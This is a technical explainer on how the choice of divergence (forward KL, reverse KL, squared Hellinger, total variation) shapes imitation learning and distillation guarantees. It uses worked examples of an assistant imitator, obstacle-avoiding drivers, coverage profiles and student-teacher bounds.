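# Choice of divergence in imitation learning guarantees: forward KL, reverse KL, Hellinger and total variation

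## Imitation as matching a distribution, and the two ways to miss

Imitation learning trains a system to perform a task from records of someone else performing it. It is useful when a task is easier to show than to specify. For example, most people can grasp a cup, but few could write down a scoring rule for grasping one well. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists self-driving cars, helicopter flight and game playing among the applications, and treats text generation as a further case. There, a language model learns to imitate human writing. Its situation is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word.

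Copying is rarely perfect, so theorems about imitation learning bound the difference between the system's behavior and the person's. The four most common measures of that difference are forward Kullback–Leibler divergence (forward KL), reverse KL, squared Hellinger distance and total variation. The same system can score close to zero on one measure and infinity on another. Anyone who argues that a system is safe because it behaves like a person therefore has to say which measure the argument uses, and why.

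### Demonstrators, imitators and trajectories

The demonstrator is the human or teacher model whose behaviour the imitator copies. For example, engineers may train a small language model to imitate a large one. Each has a policy, a rule that gives a probability to every available action in every situation. A trajectory is one complete sequence of situations and actions, such as a single drive or a written answer, and the horizon H is the number of steps in it. A 500-token answer has a horizon of 500, because each token is one step.

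From a starting situation, the policy draws an action according to its probabilities, which leads to a new situation, and this repeats for H steps to form a trajectory. Over many runs, the demonstrator produces some trajectories often and others rarely or never. P denotes this distribution over trajectories, and Q denotes the distribution that the imitator's policy produces in the same world. Imitation succeeds completely when Q = P. The simplest way to aim for this is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning on recorded demonstrations, without the imitator acting in the world during training.

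Foster and colleagues point out that the demonstrator's policy is arbitrary and need not be optimal. A learner close to P therefore copies whatever the demonstrator does, including any mistakes.

### Why a single right answer is not enough

*Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025) notes that human operators who teach a robot by steering it rarely repeat a trajectory exactly, so several actions may be valid in one state. If the robot's policy can output only one action per state, and training minimises the squared distance to the recorded actions, the policy tends towards their average, which may be something no operator would do. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, describe a racing driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A learner whose steering follows a single bell curve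 of fixed width aims between the two and hits the obstacle.

A small experiment in *LeWAM* (2026), a paper on learning to predict the world and act in it, shows the same thing. Half of the expert trajectories went through an upper door and half through a lower one, between the same start and goal. A policy trained with squared error to output one action per state mostly took the lower route, and some of its runs ended in a wall. A policy that sampled its actions from a learned distribution used both doors. This is only one toy task, but it illustrates that an imitator should match the demonstrator's probabilities, which here means taking each door half the time.

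The squared-error policy also made both kinds of error an imitator can make. Driving into a wall is an unhuman action, one that has zero or negligible probability under the demonstrator. Neglecting the upper door is missing human behaviour, because the imitator never or hardly ever does something that the demonstrator does with real probability.

How much the second error matters depends on the task. Ke and colleagues argue that copying one of the demonstrator's ways of acting is enough in many tasks. That seems right for passing an obstacle, since a driver who always goes left gets past it just as well. The argument is weaker when the neglected behaviour is a precaution. For example, a careful person asks for help only sometimes. A system that never asks may still take only actions that the person would sometimes take, but it has lost the habit that made the person careful.

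### The four measures

Let x range over everything that can happen, whether single actions or whole trajectories, and let log be the natural logarithm.

- Forward KL: KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )
- Reverse KL: KL(Q||P) = Σ Q(x) log( Q(x) / P(x) )
- Squared Hellinger distance: Σ ( √P(x) − √Q(x) )²
- Total variation (TV): ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Forward KL averages over what the demonstrator does, and training on log loss, the standard loss for language models, reduces it. Reverse KL averages over what the imitator does. Under the usual convention, stated in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026), a term in a KL divergence is zero if the probability in front of the logarithm is zero. If that probability is positive and the one in the denominator is zero, the whole divergence is infinite. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and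 Q give to any one event.

Total variation ranges from 0 to 1, squared Hellinger distance from 0 to 2, and KL from 0 to infinity. Squared Hellinger distance never exceeds KL, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) note in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Definitions differ by factors of two between papers. For example, in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, Sason and Verdú (2015) define total variation without the ½ and remark that squared Hellinger distance usually has a ½ in front.

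All four belong to one family, the f-divergences. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and compute

D_f(P||Q) = Σ Q(x) f( P(x) / Q(x) ).

Setting f(t) = t log t gives forward KL, −log t gives reverse KL, (√t − 1)² gives squared Hellinger distance, and ½|t − 1| gives total variation. Sason and Verdú show that such a divergence is never negative. If f is strictly convex at t = 1, as in all four cases, the divergence is zero only when P = Q.

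The general formula also gives a cost for each kind of error. Where the demonstrator's probability is exactly zero, each unit of the imitator's probability adds f(0). Where the imitator's probability is exactly zero, each unit of the demonstrator's probability adds the limit of f(t)/t as t grows. With the four functions above, the costs are these:

| Measure | Unhuman action, per unit of imitator probability | Missing human behaviour, per unit of demonstrator probability |
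|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0 | infinite |
| Reverse KL | infinite | 0 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1 | 1 |
| Total variation | ½ | ½ |

The finite entries depend partly on how f is written. Adding a multiple of t − 1 to f leaves the divergence unchanged but shifts some of the penalty from one column to the other. For example, forward KL has a 1 in place of its 0 when written with t log t + 1 − t. Infinite entries stay infinite under any such change. A 0 in the table therefore means that the penalty for that error appears elsewhere in the sum, not that the error goes unpenalized.

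### An assistant who sometimes asks for help

A human assistant often gets a certain kind of difficult question. She answers directly 70% of the time, asks a colleague for help 30% of the time, and never does anything else, such as inventing a source.

Imitator 1 invents a source 5% of the time and otherwise keeps the human's proportions, so it answers directly 66.5% of the time and asks for help 28.5% of the time. Imitator 2 always answers directly and never asks for help.

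| Measure | Imitator 1 (sometimes invents a source) | Imitator 2 (never asks for help) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.051 | infinite |
| Reverse KL | infinite | 0.357 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.051 | 0.327 |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Imitator 1 gives each of the human's two actions 0.95 times the probability that the human gives it. The log ratio is therefore log(1/0.95) = 0.051 for both actions, and forward KL, which is the average log ratio, is also 0.051. Inventing a source affects forward KL only by taking probability away from the other two actions, so forward KL would be the same whether this third action were harmless or catastrophic. Reverse KL is infinite because it contains the term 0.05 × log(0.05/0).

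For Imitator 2, forward KL is infinite instead of reverse KL, because it contains the term 0.30 × log(0.30/0). Reverse KL averages only over the direct answer, the one action Imitator 2 takes, so it is a modest log(1/0.7) = 0.357 even though Imitator 2 never asks for help.

Total variation and squared Hellinger distance are finite in both columns, and both measures place Imitator 1 closer to the human. That ranking depends on how much probability each imitator misplaces. If Imitator 1 invented a source 40% of the time, its total variation would be 0.40 and its squared Hellinger distance 0.45, and Imitator 2 would be closer on both measures. The KL rankings would not change, because each compares a finite value with an infinite one. The forward KL of Imitator 1 would rise only to 0.51.

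The KL divergences are infinite only because some probabilities are exactly zero. If Imitator 2 asks for help once in a thousand questions, its forward KL drops to 1.46. If the human invents a source once in a million questions, the reverse KL of Imitator 1 drops to 0.49. Language models normally give every token a nonzero probability, so in practice a neglected behaviour tends to produce a large forward KL rather than an infinite one. Because the logarithm grows slowly, even that large value may be less alarming than a reader of the table would expect.

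### From one step to a whole trajectory

KL has a further property, the chain rule, that makes it convenient for sequences. The probability of a trajectory is a product: the probability of the starting situation, the policy's probability for each action, and the world's probability for each response. In the ratio of P to Q the starting situation and the world's responses cancel, because demonstrator and imitator act in the same world. Only the two policies remain, and the logarithm turns their product into a sum. Write p and q for the probabilities that the demonstrator's and the imitator's policies give to actions at a single step, and s for the situation at that step. Then:

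- KL(P||Q) = the sum over steps of the average of KL( p(·|s) || q(·|s) ), with s drawn from the situations the demonstrator reaches
- KL(Q||P) = the sum over steps of the average of KL( q(·|s) || p(·|s) ), with s drawn from the situations the imitator reaches

Ke and colleagues derive both versions.

Step errors therefore add up. Suppose the assistant gets twenty independent questions of this kind in a day. Imitator 1's forward KL for the day is 20 × 0.051, or about 1.03, and the chance that it never invents a source is 0.95 to the power of 20, about 36%. Its total variation for the day is 0.64 and its squared Hellinger distance is 0.80. Neither is twenty times its one-question value, and neither can keep growing in proportion to the number of questions, because total variation cannot exceed 1 and squared Hellinger distance cannot exceed 2.

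The forward KL sum also covers only situations the human reaches, while the reverse KL sum covers only those the imitator reaches. Suppose a customer asks Imitator 1 a follow-up question about a source it has invented. The human never gets into that conversation, so it has weight zero in forward KL, and Imitator 1 could do anything from there on without changing the value. When the human asks for help, a colleague replies and the human has to use the reply. Imitator 2 never reaches that point, so its reverse KL would be the same even if it had no idea what to do with a colleague's advice.

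Some work on imitation compares how often each pair of situation and action occurs on average, rather than comparing whole trajectories. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) describes several algorithms in this way. Averaging discards the order of events, and Ke and colleagues prove that the divergence between the averages is never larger than the divergence between the trajectory distributions. A small divergence between the averages therefore does not by itself guarantee a small divergence between the trajectory distributions.

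### When the choice of measure matters

If the imitator were an exact copy, all four measures would be zero and the choice between them would not matter. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025), a blog post on how language models learn, argues that the two directions of KL give different results only when training falls short of the minimum, because of difficulties in optimisation or limits on what the model can represent. Too little data also makes the choice matter, since a few hundred recordings are not enough to determine the demonstrator's probabilities, especially for things the demonstrator rarely does.

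Limits on the model are the hardest of these causes to remove. The policy class is the set of imitators that training can choose from. A learning problem is realizable, or well-specified, if this class contains an exact copy of the demonstrator, and misspecified if it does not. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give examples of misspecification such as a robot that cannot see everything its demonstrator saw, a policy that uses only the present moment when the demonstrator also remembered the past, and a language model too small for the variety of text on the internet. More data and better optimisation can in principle close the gap between P and Q in a realizable problem, but some gap always remains in a misspecified one, and the choice of divergence affects what kind of gap it is. According to Liu and colleagues,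 when a student model cannot reproduce all of its teacher's behaviour, forward KL favours a student that covers the teacher's full range of responses, while reverse KL lets the student concentrate on the ones it can represent.

If the policy class contained only the assistant's two imitators, minimising forward KL would select Imitator 1, which invents sources, and minimising reverse KL would select Imitator 2, which never asks for help. If the class also contained an exact copy of the human, and there were enough data to recognise it, minimising any of the four measures would select the copy.

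## Forward KL: what log-loss training minimises

Behaviour cloning trains the imitator with log loss and never calculates forward KL, but the same imitator minimises both. Log loss needs only the probability that the imitator gave to the recorded behaviour. Forward KL also needs the demonstrator's probabilities, and a recording shows only what the demonstrator did, not how likely it was.

### From log loss to forward KL

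Average the log loss over everything the demonstrator might do, then multiply and divide by P(x) inside the logarithm:

Σ P(x) log( 1 / Q(x) )
= Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ) + Σ P(x) log( 1 / P(x) )
= KL(P||Q) + entropy of P

The entropy measures how varied the demonstrator's behaviour is. It does not depend on Q, so any change to Q that lowers the expected log loss lowers forward KL by the same amount. The assistant who asks for help 30% of the time has an entropy of 0.611. Imitator 1, which invents a source 5% of the time, has an expected log loss of 0.662, so its forward KL is the difference, 0.051.

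The same holds for whole trajectories. Apart from a term that is the same for every imitator, the log loss of a trajectory is the sum over steps of −log q(action | situation), which is the behaviour cloning loss. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) applies this to supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model trains further on example answers. Matching the demonstrator token by token leads to the same objective as matching whole answers. Matching the frequencies of situation-action pairs gives a slightly different objective that puts more weight on early tokens.

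Log loss can rank imitators, but it does not measure how far any of them is from the human. A loss of 0.662 could also come from an exact copy of a slightly more varied person. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can in general estimate forward KL from recordings, because P is unknown. The exception is when the demonstrator is itself a model, since its probabilities are available. For discrete actions such as tokens, log loss is an upper bound on forward KL, but the bound is loose when the demonstrator's behaviour is varied.

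Squared error is a special case of log loss. If the imitator's action follows a normal distribution with mean m and fixed variance v, its log loss on an expert action a is (a − m)² / (2v) plus a constant. The squared-error policies that drive between two good routes therefore also minimise forward KL, within the very restricted class of normal distributions with fixed variance.

### What each error costs

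Suppose a human asks for help with probability 0.30 and an imitator does so with probability q. Asking for help then contributes 0.30 × log(0.30/q) to forward KL. This contribution grows without limit as q approaches zero, but each tenfold cut in q adds only 0.69.

Actions a human would never take increase the forward KL only by taking probability away from human actions, as with Imitator 1. If the imitator gives them a total probability of ε, the forward KL is at least log(1/(1 − ε)), which is roughly ε when ε is small.

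An imitator that asks for help 3% of the time, instead of the human's 30%, and otherwise answers directly has a forward KL of 0.46. So does one that invents a source 37% of the time and otherwise asks for help and answers directly in the same proportions as the human.

*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes the same asymmetry during training by rewriting log loss as a reward for the model's own choices. The recorded token gets a reward that is larger when the model gave it a lower probability, and every other token gets zero. Wrong tokens lose probability only because the probabilities must add up to 1.

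### Drivers who pass an obstacle on either side

Suppose a steering value of 0 means driving straight at an obstacle. Half the human drivers have steering values centred on −1 and half on +1, and each group is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1. The imitator has to use a single normal distribution, with mean m and variance v chosen by training.

The expected log loss of such a curve is

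½ log(2πv) + (average of (x − m)² under the demonstrator) / 2v.

Setting the derivatives with respect to m and v to zero gives the demonstrator's mean, 0, for m and the demonstrator's variance, 1.01, for v. The spread within each group contributes 0.01 of that variance, and the distance between each group and the centre contributes 1. The best imitator in forward KL is therefore a wide curve centred on the obstacle. It steers between −0.5 and 0.5 about 38% of the time, while humans do so about three times in ten million.

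| Imitator | Forward KL | Chance of steering between −0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One curve at 0, standard deviation 1.005 | 1.61 | 38% |
| One curve at 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 49.3 | almost 100% |
| One curve at +1, standard deviation 0.1 | 99.3 | less than one in a million |
| Two curves at −1 and +1, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.6% |
| Two curves at −1 and +1, standard deviation 0.1 | 0 | less than one in a million |

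The imitator that always passes on the right drives exactly like half of the humans, yet it has by far the largest forward KL in the table. The curve centred at 0 with standard deviation 0.1 has half the forward KL, even though it almost always hits the obstacle. Minimising reverse KL would instead produce an imitator that passes on one side.

This matches the crashing driver that Ke and colleagues describe. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, warn that forward KL can lead a policy to put most of its probability where there are no demonstrations. The wide curve does this, with about 71% of its probability more than three human standard deviations from both −1 and +1. They note that robot policies are often normal curves of this kind, so this is a practical problem.

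The last two rows of the table show that forward KL alone does not cause the averaging. A model with two peaks can copy the drivers exactly, and even if its peaks are twice as wide as they should be, it covers both sides and rarely hits the obstacle. Averaging requires both a model that cannot represent the gap and a loss that heavily penalises leaving out either side.

Experiments fit this explanation. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019), a study of how one policy can learn from another, approximated a mixture of four normal curves with one to four curves. Four curves can match the target exactly, but when there were too few, minimising forward KL placed them between the target's peaks.

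*ABC* (2022), a paper on adversarial behavioural cloning, used a navigation task with two possible destinations and 1,000 demonstrations for each. Behavioural cloning earned more reward than the average demonstration when all the demonstrations went to one destination, but it failed when the data mixed the two. *ABC* concludes that behavioural cloning fails when the distribution of the demonstrator's actions has more than one peak. That conclusion is too general, because a policy that can represent both peaks does not have to average them.

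Unlike the single-curve driver, a language model assigns a separate probability to each token, so at any one step it can put half on "left", half on "right" and almost nothing on "straight". Over a longer answer, it may still blend behaviours if it cannot keep track of which one it began, for example by starting one proof and continuing with a step from another. Sun calls supervised fine-tuning mass-covering because it minimises forward KL, and considers it better suited to closed-ended tasks. Whether covering several kinds of answer does harm depends on whether the model can keep them separate.

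### Does log loss secure coverage?

Training on log loss with finite data can produce an imitator that never does some of the things the human does, even though such an omission can make forward KL infinite. If the human does something 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 independent recordings never show it. Maximum likelihood, which selects the imitator with the lowest log loss on the recordings, may then give this behaviour a probability of zero. In that case forward KL is infinite, although the imitator has lost only 1% of what the human does.

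Chen and colleagues use a similar example to motivate a different measure, the coverage profile:

Cov_N = the probability, when x comes from the demonstrator, that P(x)/Q(x) ≥ N

Here x is a whole response. A lower coverage profile means better coverage. For example, if humans ask for help on 30% of questions and an imitator does so on 0.1%, the imitator gives this behaviour 1/300 of its human probability. Its coverage profile is then 0.30 for every N up to 300 and zero above that.

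In Best-of-N sampling, a model produces N answers and a scoring rule selects the best one. If the model is a hundred times less likely than a human to give a good answer, it needs about a hundred times as many attempts to find it. Chen and colleagues prove that Best-of-N works if the model's coverage profile is good, and only then.

Coverage also seems to matter for reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular quotation. A model that had learned the quotation in fine-tuning quickly came to produce it reliably, while models that had not never did. But *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning samples from a policy that keeps changing, so good initial coverage may not last.

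Forward KL is the average of log(P/Q) under the demonstrator, while the coverage profile records how often this logarithm reaches log N. A small average limits how often large values can occur:

Cov_N ≤ KL(P||Q) / log(N/e), for N > e

This bound is often too weak to be useful, because the forward KL of a whole response tends to grow with its length. If the forward KL is 10, the bound requires N to be about e^100 to miss at most 10% of the demonstrator's behaviour. More careful training can't always keep forward KL small either. Chen and colleagues construct a policy class with a single parameter to show this. For any method that picks a policy from the class, there is a demonstrator in the class for which the forward KL is at least H/(4n) with probability at least 0.25, where H is the horizon and n is the number of demonstrations.

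Their main theorem avoids forward KL. It assumes that the problem is realizable, that the n demonstrations are independent and that N is at least 8. Let M(α) be the smallest number of reference policies such that every policy in the class is close to one of them, meaning that their log-probabilities differ by at most α on every prompt and response. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood imitator satisfies

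Cov_N ≲ (1/log N) × inf over ε > 0 of [ log M(ε)/n + ε ] + [ log M(c log N) + log(1/δ) ] / n

where c is a fixed positive constant and ≲ hides another. The part with ε counts policies at fine resolution, but division by log N shrinks it. The other part counts only coarse differences between policies, and fewer of these remain as N grows.

For a finite policy class, the bound is at most on the order of (log(number of policies) + log(1/δ))/n. With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this expression is about 0.0017, before multiplying by the hidden constant.

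Coverage generalises faster than log loss because the proof does not depend on how badly an imitator fails on a response. Suppose an imitator gives some recorded responses less than 1/N of the probability the demonstrator gives them. Its log loss on each is then at least log N higher than that of the demonstrator's own policy. Maximum likelihood can select this imitator only if it makes up the loss on other recordings. It probably can't make up much, because no policy is likely to fit the demonstrator's behaviour much better than the demonstrator's own policy does. Many such failures would therefore rule the imitator out. Larger failures only strengthen this argument, whereas a single very large log ratio can dominate forward KL.

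The horizon does not appear explicitly in the bound, but M can depend on it. In the simplified language models that Chen and colleagues study, this dependence is only logarithmic when there are few parameters. With very many parameters, the number of demonstrations may have to grow in proportion to the horizon. Fewer are needed if most tokens are predictable and only a few determine the course of the answer.

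The theorem also concerns the exact minimiser of log loss, which real training only approximates. For plain stochastic gradient descent with one pass over the data, Chen and colleagues construct a case where coverage does get worse with length, and show that rescaling the gradients fixes this. In a misspecified problem, coverage may depend on the smallest forward KL available in the class, although they prove better bounds for some classes.

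Their experiments trained transformers to find paths through graphs by imitating a demonstrator that chose among the valid paths. Forward KL fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. When N was large, coverage predicted whether at least one of N attempts would succeed better than forward KL did. Forward KL also grew in proportion to path length, which had no similar effect on coverage.

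The version of a model with the lowest log loss may therefore not have the best coverage. Chen and colleagues propose choosing between versions with a tournament. For each pair, it counts the recorded responses to which the other version assigns at least N times the probability. It then selects the version whose highest count across all its pairings is lowest. In the graph task, the tournament selected better versions than forward KL did. This is a single synthetic task, but it shows that a falling loss does not always mean better coverage.

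An imitator can have perfect coverage and still act unhumanly most of the time. If it acts unhumanly 85% of the time and otherwise keeps the human's proportions, it gives each human behaviour 0.15 times its usual probability. The ratio P/Q is then about 6.7, below the threshold of 8, so Cov_8 is zero. The coverage theorem on its own guarantees only that human behaviour remains among the things the imitator does. In realizable problems, maximum likelihood also has a separate finite-data guarantee in squared Hellinger distance, which does limit unhuman behaviour.

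### When many answers are correct

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can be worth little. It considers questions with many correct answers, of which the demonstrator shows only one. The learner is not told which answers are correct, but it has a list of possible marking schemes, one of which is right.

Each scheme is turned into an imitator that picks uniformly among the answers the scheme accepts, so that maximum likelihood can be applied. Suppose there is one question with 200 possible answers and two schemes. Scheme A accepts 100 answers, and scheme B, the true one, accepts 101. They have only one answer in common, and the demonstrator always gives that one.

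The imitator based on scheme A gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 1/100, while the imitator based on scheme B gives it 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore selects scheme A, however many demonstrations there are, even though the imitator based on A is right 1% of the time and the one based on B is always right. Adding more answers in the same pattern brings the selected imitator's accuracy arbitrarily close to zero.

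The demonstrator always gives the same answer, so its entropy is zero and log loss equals forward KL, which is 4.605 for scheme A and 4.615 for scheme B. Total variation and squared Hellinger distance are also slightly smaller for scheme A, and reverse KL is infinite for both. The imitators are almost equally bad by all four measures, which compare them with what the demonstrator did, and only the marking scheme distinguishes them.

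The imitator based on scheme A still covers the demonstrator, giving its answer in 1% of attempts. Joshi and colleagues prove a general form of this overlap. Let κ be the largest number of answers that any scheme accepts for any question. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, maximum likelihood trained on (log(number of schemes) + log(1/δ))/ε demonstrations gives some correct answer a probability of at least 1/κ on all but a fraction ε of questions. This helps if a reliable checker is available, because a hundred attempts with scheme A include a correct answer 63% of the time. Without a checker, the imitator is nearly always wrong. For essays, κ can grow exponentially with length, so the search may be impractical even with a checker.

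This failure depends on misspecification, since neither imitator always gives the same answer. Joshi and colleagues also consider the class of all policies that give only answers accepted by some scheme. This class contains the demonstrator, but it is so large that the recordings do not determine how an imitator behaves on new questions. If one scheme accepts only "0" and another accepts both "0" and "1", a demonstrator who always says "0" is consistent with both. Maximum likelihood then allows an imitator that says "0" on every recorded question and "1" on every new one. This is a weaker objection, because other policies with equally good log loss answer correctly, and a neural network may well learn to always say "0".

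As an alternative, Joshi and colleagues propose to learn about the marking schemes and leave the demonstrator's distribution aside. Their algorithm, which resembles one that Umar Syed and Robert Schapire published in 2007, starts by giving every scheme a weight of 1. For each question it does the following:

1. It gives the answer whose accepting schemes have the largest total weight.
2. It looks at the demonstrator's answer and discards every scheme that rejects it.
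3. It doubles the weight of each remaining scheme that would have rejected its own answer.

The total weight never increases, because the algorithm chooses the answer with the most weight behind it and so discards at least as much weight as it adds. The true scheme always survives, and its weight doubles with each mistake, reaching 2^k after k mistakes. This weight cannot exceed the initial total, which is the number of schemes. A million schemes therefore allow at most 19 mistakes, as long as the demonstrator is always correct. In the example with 200 answers, the algorithm makes no mistakes, because both schemes accept the demonstrated answer.

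The method is not yet practical for language models, because a direct implementation has to store every scheme, and the number of schemes grows exponentially with the number of parameters. It is also designed to produce correct answers rather than to match P. Joshi and colleagues argue that a system that answers questions should be correct but need not reproduce the variety of a particular person's answers. This is convincing for a mathematical proof, where any valid version will do, but less so for a system whose safety argument depends on its resembling a person.

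*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) extends the analysis to demonstrators who make mistakes. Suppose only one of two answers is correct, and the demonstrator chooses it 52% of the time. A learner that may give only one answer must detect this small preference to come within one percentage point of the demonstrator's accuracy. In general, the number of demonstrations it needs grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall. A learner that may give two answers can give both, and the number needed falls to the order of 1/ε. However, giving both helps only if someone can pick out the better answer before anyone acts on either.

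## Reverse KL: penalising what the demonstrator would not do

Reverse KL averages over the imitator's actions, so it directly penalises the imitator for actions a human would not take, and the penalty grows as the demonstrator becomes less likely to take them.

### Surprise and entropy

Splitting the logarithm in the definition gives

KL(Q||P) = Σ Q(x) log( 1 / P(x) ) − Σ Q(x) log( 1 / Q(x) )
= average surprise under the demonstrator − entropy of Q

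The surprise of an action is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. In the assistant's case, a direct answer (70%) has a surprise of 0.36 and a request for help (30%) has a surprise of 1.20. An action she takes once in a million questions has a surprise of 13.8, and an action she never takes has an infinite surprise.

An imitator that minimised surprise alone would always take the demonstrator's most likely action. Imitator 2, which always answers directly, has an average surprise of 0.357, while an exact copy of the assistant has 0.611. Subtracting entropy reverses this ranking. The copy's entropy is also 0.611, so its reverse KL is zero, whereas Imitator 2 never varies, so its entropy is zero and its reverse KL remains 0.357. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) describes training on reverse KL as a balance between the teacher's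 preferences, which pull the student towards the teacher's modes, and entropy, which spreads the student's probability out.

Minimising reverse KL produces an exact copy of the demonstrator only if the entropy term has its full weight. If training halved that weight, the best imitator would give each action a probability proportional to P(x)², and it would ask for help 15.5% of the time instead of 30%. Forward KL does not have this problem because its entropy term depends only on the demonstrator, so training cannot change it.

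### Passing the obstacle on one side

In the obstacle example, half of the drivers choose steering values near −1 and half near +1, and the imitator has to use a single normal curve. If it copies the drivers near +1 exactly, it gives every steering value it uses about twice the probability that the drivers as a whole give it, so the reverse KL is about log 2, or 0.69. Every other normal curve has a higher reverse KL, except the matching one near −1.

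| Imitator | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| One curve at 0, standard deviation 1.005 | 1.61 | 18.2 |
| One curve at 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 49.3 | 42.7 |
| One curve at +1, standard deviation 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.69 |
| Two curves at −1 and +1, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Two curves at −1 and +1, standard deviation 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The wide curve that minimises forward KL has a reverse KL of 18.2, because an imitator following it often steers where humans almost never do. The one-sided imitator almost never steers at the obstacle. Left and right are equally good, and Ke and colleagues note that the starting point of training can determine which side the imitator chooses.

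Reverse KL is also lower for the one-sided driver (0.69), which omits half of what humans do, than for the imitator that uses both sides but steers with twice the proper spread (0.81).

### What a dropped behaviour costs

The value log 2 is a case of a general rule. Suppose the demonstrator's behaviour consists of separate modes that share no trajectories. Mode j has weight w_j, and P_j is the distribution within it. If the imitator stays inside mode j, then P(x) = w_j P_j(x) for everything it does, and therefore

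KL(Q||P) = Σ Q(x) log( Q(x) / (w_j P_j(x)) )
= KL(Q||P_j) − log w_j

An imitator that copies mode j exactly and drops the rest incurs a reverse KL of −log w_j. This penalty depends only on the weight of the mode it keeps, not on how many other modes it loses or what they are. If it keeps a mode of weight 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 whether it has lost one other mode or five hundred. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) derive this formula in *CoDMD*, a paper on compressing video generators, and conclude that reverse KL never penalises the absence of other modes. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since −log w_j grows with the total weight lost.

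The same calculation applies if the imitator keeps several modes in their original proportions, with w_j replaced by their total weight. Dropping a precaution that appears in 1% of trajectories then gives a reverse KL of 0.01, about the same as doing something 0.16% of the time that the demonstrator does one time in a million. But the penalty for a dropped habit accumulates over a long task. If Imitator 2 answers twenty independent questions, its reverse KL is 7.1, because the human answers all twenty directly only 0.08% of the time.

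Minimising reverse KL can also lead an imitator to choose a rare mode over the most common one. Suppose the demonstrator acts in one way 90% of the time, and the best available imitation of that mode has a divergence of 3 nats from it. The reverse KL from the demonstrator's full distribution is then about 3.1 nats. If the imitator can copy the remaining 10% exactly, its reverse KL is only 2.3 nats, so minimising reverse KL selects the rare behaviour.

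### What demonstrations alone do not supply

Log loss needs only recordings of the demonstrator. Computing reverse KL directly also requires running the imitator, because the average is over the imitator's behaviour, and the situations it reaches change during training. The learner also needs the demonstrator's probability for each action the imitator takes. When the demonstrator is a teacher model, it can calculate this probability for any token in any text.

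A human watching the imitator can say what they would have done, but not with what probability. The learner can instead estimate the ratio of P to Q with a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the imitator's. Arenz and Neumann explain that, with equal numbers of examples from each side, the log-odds of an ideal discriminator equal log(P(x)/Q(x)). Training then rewards the imitator for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as human, and updates the discriminator as the imitator changes. They warn that the ratio is hard to estimate where examples are scarce. This is a serious weakness here, because the penalty for an action the human would rarely take depends on how small its human probability is, and a few thousand recordings cannot distinguish one in a million from zero. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (Chang, Huang and colleagues,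 2024) adds that fresh trajectories are demanding to collect, but trajectories from earlier versions of the imitator follow a different distribution, and corrections for this tend to be noisy.

### Guarantees for a student and a teacher

Liu and colleagues analyse distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher model. The learner picks a student from a finite policy class, which need not contain a copy of the teacher, after seeing n trajectories. Their guarantees have the following form and hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

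reverse KL of the chosen student ≤ C_app × (smallest reverse KL in the class) + C_est × log(number of policies / δ) / n

All divergences here are over whole trajectories. C_app is the approximation factor, and C_est determines how much data the learner needs.

The trajectories may come from students that the learner selects during training (online data) or from the teacher (offline data). In either case, the teacher may reveal its whole distribution over actions in each situation (full feedback) or only the probability it gives to the action taken (action feedback).

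There must be some limit on how far students can stray, because one rare action can dominate both reverse KL and training. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) shows that the gradient of reverse KL has no upper limit that holds for all teachers and students, whereas the gradient of forward KL has one. Liu and colleagues use two assumptions. Let K be the sum of the one-step reverse KLs along a single trajectory, so that the student's reverse KL is the average of K over its trajectories.

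- Moment bound: for every student in the class, the average of K² is at most B times the average of K.
- Ratio bound: no student gives any trajectory more than e^(B∞) times the teacher's probability.

The moment bound limits how much of a student's reverse KL can come from rare trajectories with a very large K. The ratio bound is stronger and implies the moment bound with B = 4(B∞ + 1). Both bounds rule out students that ever do something the teacher gives zero probability. This restriction is reasonable when the teacher is a language model, but less so when the teacher is a person who would never do certain things.

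| Data | Feedback | Assumption | C_app | C_est |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online or offline | Full | Moment bound | order B | order B |
| Offline | Action | Ratio bound | order B∞ | order B∞ |
| Online | Action | Ratio bound | not determined | at least order B∞ m / log(em) |

Here m is the smallest of the number of actions, the number of policies and e^(B∞). The approximation factors are the best possible for methods that also have the best possible C_est.

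The horizon H does not appear in the table, but it can enter through B. Suppose we know only that a student never gives a token more than e times the teacher's probability. Over a 500-token answer the ratio could then reach e^500, so B∞ would have to be 500. Liu and colleagues say that the absence of H from their bounds does not make them independent of the horizon.

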